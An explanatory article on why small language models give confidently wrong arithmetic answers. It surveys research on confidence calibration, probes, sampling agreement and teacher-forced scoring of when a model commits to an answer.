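# Confabulated arithmetic answers in small language models

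## Arithmetic answers, confabulation and the measurements used to study them

A confabulated arithmetic answer is a wrong number that a language model presents as the result without expressing doubt. Small language models, those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often produce such answers when a user asks for a sum or a product without letting them write out the steps. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 1 × 21 and told it to answer with only the integer. The model returned 42, although it had correctly answered all 400 products of numbers from 1 to 20 under the same instruction. Nothing in the output marks 42 as less reliable than those answers.

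### How a model produces a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Some models split every number into single digits, while others have tokens for two or three digits at a time, so 986 can be one token. Sato shows the digit-by-digit case with 28 × 43. The model reads "28 × 43 =" and produces 1. It then reads the same text with the 1 attached and produces 2, and it repeats this step to produce 0 and 4. Long multiplication on paper starts from the ones and carries leftward, but the model has to generate the thousands digit before it has written any of the digits that might change it.

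Longer tokens reduce the number of steps but seem to introduce other errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much larger commercial models on long additions. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to misalign the two numbers by exactly three places, which is consistent with tokens that each contain several digits.

Each step passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token position, the hidden state, and each layer updates it. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for each of its roughly 152,000 tokens. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

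p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same output each time, whereas sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the example above, greedy decoding would yield 42 on every run whether 4 was slightly or much more probable than 2 as the first digit, so the repetition alone is not evidence of a strong preference. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If 4 has probability 0.4 and 2 then has probability 0.95, the string "42" has probability 0.38.

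Greedy decoding can also miss the answer with the highest total probability when that probability is split among several ways of writing it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give a factual example where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. About half the probability was split among the correct openings "Saint", "St" and "C", so greedy decoding picked the fragment "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31. Numbers can be written in fewer ways than names, but 1204 and 1,204 are different token sequences. This complicates teacher forcing, in which researchers feed the model a fixed answer and record the probability of each token.

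### Why researchers use arithmetic

Arithmetic problems have exact answers, so a few lines of code can grade a product. Factual benchmarks often lack an exact answer key. In Kazei's set, for example, nobody verified the reference answers to 400 of the 784 questions, and a language model graded the replies. Grading arithmetic still requires some judgement about which number counts as the reply. Bie and colleagues remove commas and take the string of digits closest to the true sum, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" is marked correct when the true sum is 1234.

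Researchers can also generate an unlimited number of problems. Bie and colleagues generated 100 additions for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and Sato tested all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99. Researchers can make a problem harder by adding digits or by choosing digits that force a carry. But Sato found that carries hurt accuracy more as models grew, and that the smallest models did better on products that appear often in C4, a public collection of web text, than on rarer ones. The correlation between frequency and correctness was 0.27 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.11 at 7 billion and 0.04 at 72 billion. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorized products towards rules. If so, two problems with the same number of digits and carries can differ in difficulty for a small model because one is more common on the web.

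With numerical answers, researchers can also measure the size of an error. Yadav (2026), in the blog post *When LLMs Multiply!!*, gave several small models a few hundred prompts such as "What is 347 times 892?", with greedy decoding and no intermediate steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 7% of the products exactly right, but 93% of its answers had the right order of magnitude, so a reader checking only for a plausible size would have accepted nearly all of them.

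These results apply to small models answering directly, not to current frontier systems. Large models from 2025 shared the weakness to some degree. Those that Bie and colleagues tested lost accuracy on long additions when told to write only the answer, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. In Sato's test, GPT-5.2 got every product of numbers up to 126 right, then answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. Newer systems have since replaced these models, and a system that writes out its working or passes the calculation to a program is performing a different task.

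### Two meanings of confabulation

The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, describe it as producing incorrect details without recognizing that they are incorrect, as happens in dementia and after some brain injuries. They argue that it is a better name for what others call AI hallucination, because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus and language models have no sensory experience. A March 2023 blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, had already argued for the same term based on how models learn. In training text, the words that lead up to a fact are usually followed by the fact, so a model that lacks the fact still produces something plausible in its place.

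The analogy fits arithmetic less closely. A patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory, but a model might compute the product of two numbers without having stored it.

Researchers have since given "confabulation" two nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The definition explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently, including systematic failures of reasoning. To measure semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability. Grouping is trivial for numerical answers. Ten samples of 42 give an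 entropy of 0, and five of 42 with five of 21 give about 0.69.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist when they reword the question, vary the instruction and change the decoding settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if no variant produces either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. (Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.) The two definitions overlap, because a model that gives a different wrong number every time, and never the right one, satisfies both.

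Counting how often a model repeats a wrong answer separates confident errors from uncertain ones more cleanly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this for factual questions on which the greedy answer and all five samples are wrong. It classifies an error as uncertain if at most two samples repeat the greedy answer, and as confident if at least four do. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem could be of either kind, and a user who sees only one reply cannot tell which.

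The available evidence does not all bear on the same group:

- Semantic entropy concerns errors that vary between samples. So does *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which estimates that variation from hidden states.
- Work on commitment, the point after which a model's probabilities favour one answer and no longer switch, concerns answers with a stable lead. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines that point by the model's own final answer, which may be right or wrong.
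- Detectors that learn from right and wrong answers usually see one answer per question, so their training data mix varying errors with repeated ones. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) works this way with three-digit additions.
- Experiments that alter hidden states mix the two as well, unless the researchers first sort the errors by repeated sampling.

### Wrong, probable, sure and detectable

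A wrong answer can have a low probability, and a model can rate an answer as certain even when its hidden states contain signs of an error. Correctness, probability, the model's certainty rating and signs of error in the hidden states therefore need separate measurements.

| Property | How researchers check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | Compare it with the exact result | How strongly the model favoured it |
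| The model gives it high probability | Read the token probabilities or sample repeatedly | Whether it is right |
| The model says it is sure | Ask for a rating in words or numbers | Whether the rating tracks errors |
| The model holds information that it is wrong | Look for a pattern in the hidden states | Whether the model uses that information |

Sato's record of 1 × 21 = 42 shows that the answer is wrong and that its digits scored higher than the alternatives at each step. The record doesn't include probabilities, a confidence rating or hidden states.

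The probability a model assigns to its answer is a weak guide to correctness, at least on facts. In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. Stated confidence was no better a guide in several studies of written reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that the confidence models expressed while solving problems rarely reflected errors as they occurred. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found nearly the same stated confidence for right and wrong solutions, although the two could be distinguished well from the models' hidden states. Models in these studies of written reasoning wrote out their steps, so the results need separate confirmation for answers given immediately.

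The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model expresses doubt. In the factual tests by Kim and colleagues, 36% of wrong answers were confabulations when every instruction asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and most of the difference shifted to answers that expressed uncertainty. Arithmetic prompts typically ask only for the number, which partly explains why the answers don't express doubt.

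*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a signal in the hidden states that almost perfectly detected a corrupted step earlier in the context, but the same signal did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Evidence that hidden states encode a problem in the context therefore does not show that they encode an error in the model's own answer.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, s = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To build an error probe, researchers run many problems, save the hidden states, label each answer right or wrong, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Success shows only that the information can be read from the hidden states. Yadav's probe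 on Qwen2.5-1.5B explained over 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the product, in the same setup where the model got 7% of products right. A similar probe worked almost as well on addition prompts, which don't require multiplication. Both numbers are in the prompt, so the probe can combine them itself. An error probe may likewise be picking up how hard the question looks, so careful studies compare it with a prompt-feature baseline, a predictor that uses only the question.

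Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Plain accuracy can mislead when errors are very common. On Yadav's products, a detector that marked every answer as wrong would be 93% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across the question sets and models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, against 0.69 for a probe-like classifier on the final hidden state. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show what threshold to use for flagging an answer or how many correct answers a user would have to recheck.

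Steering tests what happens when researchers change the hidden state while the model runs. They choose a vector v, often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of answers, and replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Activation patching instead copies or blends in hidden states from another run. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has some influence on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. How well steering appears to work depends heavily on the outcome measured. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B so that its wrong factual answers began with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third of those replies became actual refusals. Turning a wrong product into the right one is harder still, because steering would have to produce particular digits. A signal can also predict errors even though altering it does not correct them, and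 *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* calls such a signal diagnostic.

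## The wrong answers small models give and the confidence they express

Small models often get the size of a product right while getting its digits wrong. Yadav's June 2026 post on a personal blog reports this pattern in five models run on local hardware. Each model answered a few hundred multiplication problems, mostly with two- and three-digit numbers, using greedy decoding and no written working. Yadav capped each reply at 12 tokens.

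Yadav scored every reply on two tests. The exact test required the true product, while the order-of-magnitude test required only the right number of digits. The product of 347 and 892 is 309,524, so any reply from 100,000 to 999,999 would pass the order-of-magnitude test.

| Model | Exactly right | Right order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 100% |
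| Phi-3-mini | 13% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 79% |

The order-of-magnitude score is lenient, because the length of a product depends mostly on the lengths of the two numbers. Adding the digit counts gives a prediction of six digits for every product of two three-digit numbers, which is right for about 82% of random pairs. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B scored below 82%. The two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B scored above it, which suggests that their answers reflected the values of the numbers as well as their lengths.

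Yadav checked two other explanations for the low exact scores. Raising the cap on reply length from 12 to 48 tokens left Qwen2.5-1.5B at about 9%, so truncated replies were not the main cause. With the same style of prompt for addition, the model got 92% of the sums exactly right and 99% to the right order of magnitude, so the terse format alone doesn't explain the failures on multiplication.

### Accuracy by number of digits

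In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five models of roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters bare prompts to complete, such as "347 × 892 =". The 16,991 problems included every product of one- and two-digit numbers and random samples of longer ones, up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the test.

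More than half of those problems had no operand longer than two digits, so the overall scores don't show how steeply accuracy falls as the operands get longer. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of these shorter problems right but only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers. Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 40% when multiplying two two-digit numbers to 18% for two digits by three, 2.6% for three by three and 0.8% for three by four.

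Bolton and colleagues also measured the relative error of the wrong answers, |ŷ − y| / y, where y is the true product and ŷ is the model's answer. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1%, equivalent to missing a product of 309,524 by about 3,400. This is much closer than the right number of digits alone would guarantee, since an answer of 999,999 would also have six digits but a relative error of 223%.

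The wrong digits followed a pattern. Qwen3.5-2B produced 3,542 incorrect tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Random errors would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were off by one. Random errors would not produce these patterns, which depend on how a model computes the product internally.

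Short additions cause small models much less trouble. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B answered all of its simple additions and subtractions correctly, and that OLMo 2 7B got at least 99% of both right. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to only 1.04% of 319,972 additions with sums below 1,000. Wrong products tend to be close to the correct answer, but many of Gemma 2 2B's wrong sums were not. All but one of the 3,329 wrong sums had an incorrect hundreds digit, and the roughly one third that also had a correct tens digit were off by at least 91.

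Accuracy on longer additions varies more between models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists scores for four models by number of digits:

| Model | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 99% | 83% | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 80% | 58% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 77% | 72% | 37% | 59% |

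The Qwen figures may be unreliable. It is hard to believe that a 7-billion-parameter model misses almost a quarter of one-digit problems, or that it adds six-digit numbers more reliably than four-digit ones. *Addition in Four Movements* describes the scored task only loosely, and unexpected reply formats may have lowered the scores. A decline in accuracy as numbers get longer would not be unique to small models. Bie and colleagues found that most of the much larger models they tested already made errors on 20-digit additions.

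### What the magnitude probe can and cannot show

A model that gets the size of a product right but the digits wrong might have computed the product correctly and then failed to write it out. Yadav leans towards this explanation, partly because of the blog post's probe experiments, which trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states to predict the logarithm of the product. At layer 4, before the model had generated any of its answer, the probe explained 98.7% of the variation (R² = 0.987).

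The same kind of probe reached 0.985 on addition prompts, so the score can't be evidence of multiplication. The logarithm makes the probe's task easy, because

log(a × b) = log a + log b.

A linear probe only has to find the size of each operand in the prompt and add the two. Hidden states at the operands' digit tokens gave an R² of about 0.98, and including the last prompt token added only about 0.01. Yadav acknowledges most of these limits and does not claim to have found a multiplication circuit. The probe results do not show whether the model ever represented the exact product.

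Another test supports the simpler explanation. Yadav shifted the hidden states of addition prompts in the average direction that separated them from those of multiplication prompts. A classifier then identified the operation as multiplication, but the probes' estimates of the product and the sum barely changed. The direction marked which operation the prompt requested, but shifting along it did not change the encoded magnitude from a sum to a product.

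### How to compute confidence from the output

A multiplication answer alone doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Researchers therefore estimate the model's confidence from token probabilities, from a rating the model writes, or from agreement among repeated answers.

To measure confidence from token probabilities, a researcher records the probability of each token as the model generates it, decides which tokens count, and combines their values. In the earlier example, the tokens of "42" had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.95, so their product was 0.38. Longer answers get lower products merely because they contain more factors, so researchers often take a geometric mean, here √0.38 ≈ 0.62, or an arithmetic mean, here 0.675. Measuring confidence this way requires no extra generation, but it does require software that exposes the probabilities, and some deployed products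 don't.

Researchers can collect a model's stated confidence through any text interface. They prompt the model for a rating, typically from 0 to 100, either in the same reply as the answer or in a follow-up, and a program extracts the number. This takes a few more tokens and sometimes a second call.

A related method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies instead of the written reply:

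P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

Checking a model's confidence in an answer normally requires the model to process the original question and answer again. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, cut the number of tokens processed for this check by 88% by appending the confidence question to the original reply while the model's computations for that reply were still in memory.

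To measure agreement, a researcher draws several answers to the same prompt, extracts the final number from each and calculates the share that match. This method needs no access to probabilities. Semantic entropy can also summarize the same samples. Five samples require roughly five times as much generation as one, though a device can generate them in parallel to save time.

The same model will seem more consistent at a low sampling temperature than at a high one. Before sampling, the software divides the logits by the temperature, and a value below 1 makes the leading token more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70–30 split between two tokens becomes about 84–16.

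### Token probabilities after written working

Ma and colleagues tested several confidence estimates based on token probabilities, including P(True), on math word problems where the models wrote out their steps before the final number. They measured calibration, which is whether answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, ideally 0, is calculated by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band.

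Llama-3.2-3B solved 77.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 25.8% of those in GSMHard, a version with much larger numbers. The calibration error for its answer tokens was 0.218 on GSM8K and 0.725 on GSMHard. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply an average answer probability of about 99% on GSM8K and 98% on GSMHard, so the model's confidence hardly changed even though its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points.

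Written working helps explain why models can be confident in wrong answers. Once a model has worked its way to a wrong number, that number can be a highly probable final answer because it follows from the steps before it. Ma and colleagues got lower calibration errors by averaging token probabilities over the entire reply, where small dips accumulated. For Llama-3.2-3B, the geometric mean over all tokens reduced the error to 0.092 on GSM8K but only to 0.597 on GSMHard. Neither the explanation nor the remedy applies directly to a model that answers a multiplication without writing any steps.

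Developers can correct such overconfidence with labelled examples. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy, reduced the calibration error on GSMHard from 0.725 to 0.027. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, as few as 50 examples helped considerably. But the correction never reverses the order of two answers, so a wrong answer with a higher raw score than a right one can't end up with a lower score. Confidence scores can therefore be well calibrated overall but still be poor at identifying individual errors.

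### Ratings close to 100

Small models' written confidence ratings vary too little to be very useful, at least on factual questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones somewhat more often than chance. Most of that ranking ability came from the small minority of ratings below the ceiling. Token probabilities explained almost none of the variation in the ratings.

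When asked to express their confidence using ten verbal categories, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% when they gave percentages. Cacioli attributes the drop to the particular prompt and doesn't rule out that simpler categories would work.

A model's written confidence can differ greatly from its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) recorded both for five models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions that the models answered correctly 16% to 29% of the time. Written confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and the probability of the chosen option by 25 to 60 points, so the token probabilities reflected some of the difficulty that written confidence did not. On easier benchmarks, written confidence was often as well calibrated as the probabilities,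 or better.

Models can also fail to give a usable confidence rating. When Karmakar and Chatterjee rephrased a sentiment test, Mistral-7B returned a usable number in just 0.2% of cases. It usually complied with other phrasings, so a developer who tested a single prompt could easily miss the problem.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B judge whether its own answers to GSM8K and to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were correct. The model judged its first answer correct on every question, so its judgements gave no information about which answers were wrong.

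These studies used trivia, multiple-choice questions and problems with written solutions, and none of them included confidence ratings for a bare sum or product. Arithmetic could be different, since a model might have learned that long multiplications often go wrong. But the ratings would have to vary far more than they did in these tests to be useful for spotting individual errors.

### An audit of a model on consumer devices

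Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. Apps receive the model's text but not the underlying probabilities, so the audit tested whether a developer or user could tell from the text alone when the model was wrong.

Pandey and colleagues compared possible warning signs of wrong answers using questions from TriviaQA, which test recall of facts, and problems from GSM8K, which require several steps of calculation. They fixed the questions in advance and used separate sets for tuning and evaluation. The model answered in free text because the structured output format suppressed the working that some of the signs rely on. They tested how well each sign predicted the same right-or-wrong labels.

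| Signal | Replies needed | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging relative to checking in the text | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Hedging measure combined with stated confidence | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Stated confidence averaged about 99% and predicted correctness little better than guessing on either GSM8K or trivia. Reply length helped somewhat on GSM8K, probably because harder problems led to longer working, but didn't help on trivia. It would probably help little with bare products, where reply length depends mainly on the number of digits. Agreement was the only signal that worked on both sets.

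Pandey and colleagues separately tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones. They compiled 858 right and 2,161 wrong short factual answers, all with a stated confidence of at least 80, and measured 15 features visible to a user, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 features reached an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566. Errors by Gemma-3-4B were about equally hard to spot, at 0.542, while those by Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B were somewhat easier.

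The appearance test did not include GSM8K. A bare number has even fewer visible features than a short factual answer, although arithmetic allows a few checks. For example, the product of 347 and 892 must end in 4 because 7 × 2 = 14. Such a check catches only some errors, and using a calculator is just as easy.

Pandey and colleagues also used agreement as a filter, withholding an answer when five samples disagreed too much. They tested it on 103 factual questions. Without the filter, the model gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With it, the model answered 29 questions and got 24 right, which meant 54 fewer wrong answers but also 20 fewer right ones. The audit reports only one setting of the filter, and a looser threshold would let through more answers of both kinds.

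The audit covers one vendor's model, and the logs don't record which software version ran. Its finding about ratings still fits Cacioli's results from other model families.

### When the same wrong number recurs

Agreement between samples helps detect errors only if wrong answers vary. If a model gives a particular wrong number with probability p, then k independent samples will all return it with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.38, five samples all agree on the wrong number less than 1% of the time. At p = 0.95, they do so 77% of the time, and the error then looks the same as a confident correct answer. Even 15 samples would all agree on it 46% of the time.

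In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on factual questions. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They then built two test sets for each model, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which the errors varied. These are the AUROC values on SciQ, a set of science questions:

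| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, varying errors | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5-7B, varying errors | Qwen2.5-7B, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these signals on varying errors but nearly useless on repeated ones. Unanimous samples have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so a repeated error can tie with a unanimous correct answer but can never score higher than a correct one. If a fraction q of the correct answers are unanimous, and ties count half, the AUROC is q/2 and cannot exceed 0.5. P(True) did better on repeated errors because it doesn't depend on variation between samples, but it was still a weak detector.

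Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the larger models, errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer, while errors that repeated across samples were about as common or slightly more common. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

For mathematics, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured repetition with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples and nₐ of them give the answer a, the index is

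C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If four of six wrong samples are 42 and the other two are 31, C, the fraction of pairs of wrong samples that match, is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, C averaged 0.379 on MATH-500 and 0.141 on harder competition problems from AIME. With reasoning on, the averages rose to 0.509 and 0.263. The model made fewer errors when it reasoned, but its wrong answers were more likely to match each other.

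Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a simple majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. In Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

None of these experiments shows how often a small model repeats the same wrong product. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) comes closest. It collected answers to multiplication problems from an ensemble of 50 and kept only replies that contained a single integer, which excluded written working. Answers varied more on problems with more digits. Agreement among answers should therefore be most useful on long multiplications, where small models fail most often, and less useful on short ones if a model keeps giving the same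 wrong product.

A second model can expose some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. Tan and colleagues found that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the factual questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

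## Teacher-forced scoring as a test of when a model commits to a number

When a model answers 27 × 14 with 368, the output doesn't show how likely the model was to write the correct answer, 378. Repeated sampling can estimate this, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up only about once in a thousand samples. In teacher forcing, researchers feed the model a fixed answer and measure its probability directly. They can score the number the model wrote, the correct number or any other number in the same way.

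### Continuation scores

The continuation score of an answer y after a prompt x is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

S(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y_<t)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and y_<t are the answer tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the score S is in nats, and exp(S) is the probability of the whole answer. A score of 0 would mean the model gave every answer token a probability of 1. As with logits, an answer that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

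In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a model that handles numbers one digit at a time writes 368 for 27 × 14. Researchers then use teacher forcing to score both 368 and the correct answer, 378.

| Position | Written answer, 368 | Correct answer, 378 | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Second digit | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Third digit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
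| Whole answer | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The scores are −0.75 for 368 and −1.21 for 378. The entire 0.45-nat gap arises at the second digit, where the model gave 6 a higher probability than 7.

Averaging over tokens hides this. The mean log-probabilities are −0.25 and −0.40, a gap of 0.15, and a model that gave the wrong answer slightly higher probability at each of the three digits could produce the same averages. If the product had six digits and the two answers differed in one, the gap would shrink to 0.08, even though the odds between them would be the same.

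A score also has to include the end of the answer. Without an end marker, the unfinished answer "37" would have a probability of 0.33 in this example and score higher than 378. The software described in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by ending every candidate answer to an addition with a marker. It scores each candidate in a single pass through the model and takes the most probable one as the model's top choice, whether or not the model would generate it.

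If a number can be written in several ways, researchers can add up the probabilities of each form before taking the logarithm. If "1204" has a probability of 0.30 and "1,204" has a probability of 0.15, the answer's total probability is 0.45.

### When a preference settles

Researchers can find when a model's preference stops changing by scoring the same candidate answers at successive points in a reply. *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, by Long Zhang and colleagues at South China University of Technology, applies this method to yes-or-no questions about sums. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with greedy decoding. In the basic task, the model was asked whether a + b + c + d was even. It filled in a five-line template with the two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the answer, yes or no.

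At every token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues forced both possible verdicts and computed the log-odds

δ = S(yes) − S(no).

The share of probability that goes to "yes", counting only these two answers, is 1 / (1 + exp(−δ)). A δ of 0 is an even split, and a δ of 2 gives "yes" 88%. Three further definitions turn δ into a measure of time:

- Answer onset is the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the text.
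- Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the eventual answer leads with |δ| of at least 2 and after which the lead never changes sides.
- Lead is the number of tokens between commitment time and onset.

Suppose δ at seven successive tokens is −1.0, 3.0, −0.5, 1.2, 2.4, 1.8 and 4.0, and the model writes "yes" at the eighth. The 3.0 at the second token doesn't count, because δ favors "no" again at the third. The commitment time is the fifth token, so the lead is 3 tokens.

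Under greedy decoding, rerunning the model from a point partway through its original output can't show when it committed to an answer, because the rerun reproduces the rest of that output exactly. In the multiplication example, a greedy rerun after the first digit would yield 368 every time, even though the model gave 7 a probability of 0.35. δ avoids this problem because it depends on the probabilities of both answers.

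Besides the basic task, Zhang and colleagues tested a reworded prompt, a version with "affirmative" and "negative" as the verdicts, and a task that asked whether a + b was greater than c + d. They repeated all four with stricter templates.

| Task | Replies | Accuracy | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 100% | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| Even or odd, reworded | 96 | 100% | 19.7 tokens | 4.7 tokens |
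| Even or odd, other verdict words | 96 | 100% | 17.2 tokens | 4.2 tokens |
| Which sum is greater | 64 | 84% | 31.1 tokens | 13.7 tokens |

Qwen3-4B thus settled on its verdict 17 to 31 tokens early on average. The lead is at least 1 by definition, so only its size is informative. For the even-or-odd tasks, the means are well above the medians of 9 or 10 tokens. With the stricter templates, the lead was so short that it may cover little more than the text between the word "even" or "odd", which already gives the answer, and the verdict itself.

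On the comparison task, the model settled much earlier, 31 tokens before it stated its verdict. The verdict appeared after about 37 tokens on average, so the model had committed within roughly the first six. A rough sense of which numbers are bigger is often enough for a comparison, whereas the parity of a sum depends on the last digit of every number.

The comparison task is also the only one of the four with wrong answers, ten in all. Qwen3-4B committed to eight of them before writing the verdict, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct answers. It never committed on the other two. The settled answer always matched the final verdict because, by definition, a preference counts as settled only if it agrees with that verdict. Since a settled preference can be wrong, commitment is not a sign of correctness.

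The wrong replies looked less stable. In the eight committed ones, the leading answer changed 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7 times in the correct replies, and the final margin was smaller, at 6.2 nats against 13.8. Ten errors are too few to show whether instability could serve as a warning sign.

A large δ partway through a reply doesn't mean the model has settled on an answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped as soon as |δ| reached 2 and its sign had held for three tokens. The leading answer at that point matched the eventual one 95% of the time on the comparison task, but only 51% to 52% of the time on the even-or-odd tasks, which is no better than chance. Rules tuned on the stricter templates matched on 90% to 100% of held-out replies, but they typically stopped only well into the reply.

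A linear regression on the hidden states predicted δ with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 within a single prompt format. The correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 when the regression was trained only on the other formats and tested on the reworded prompt.

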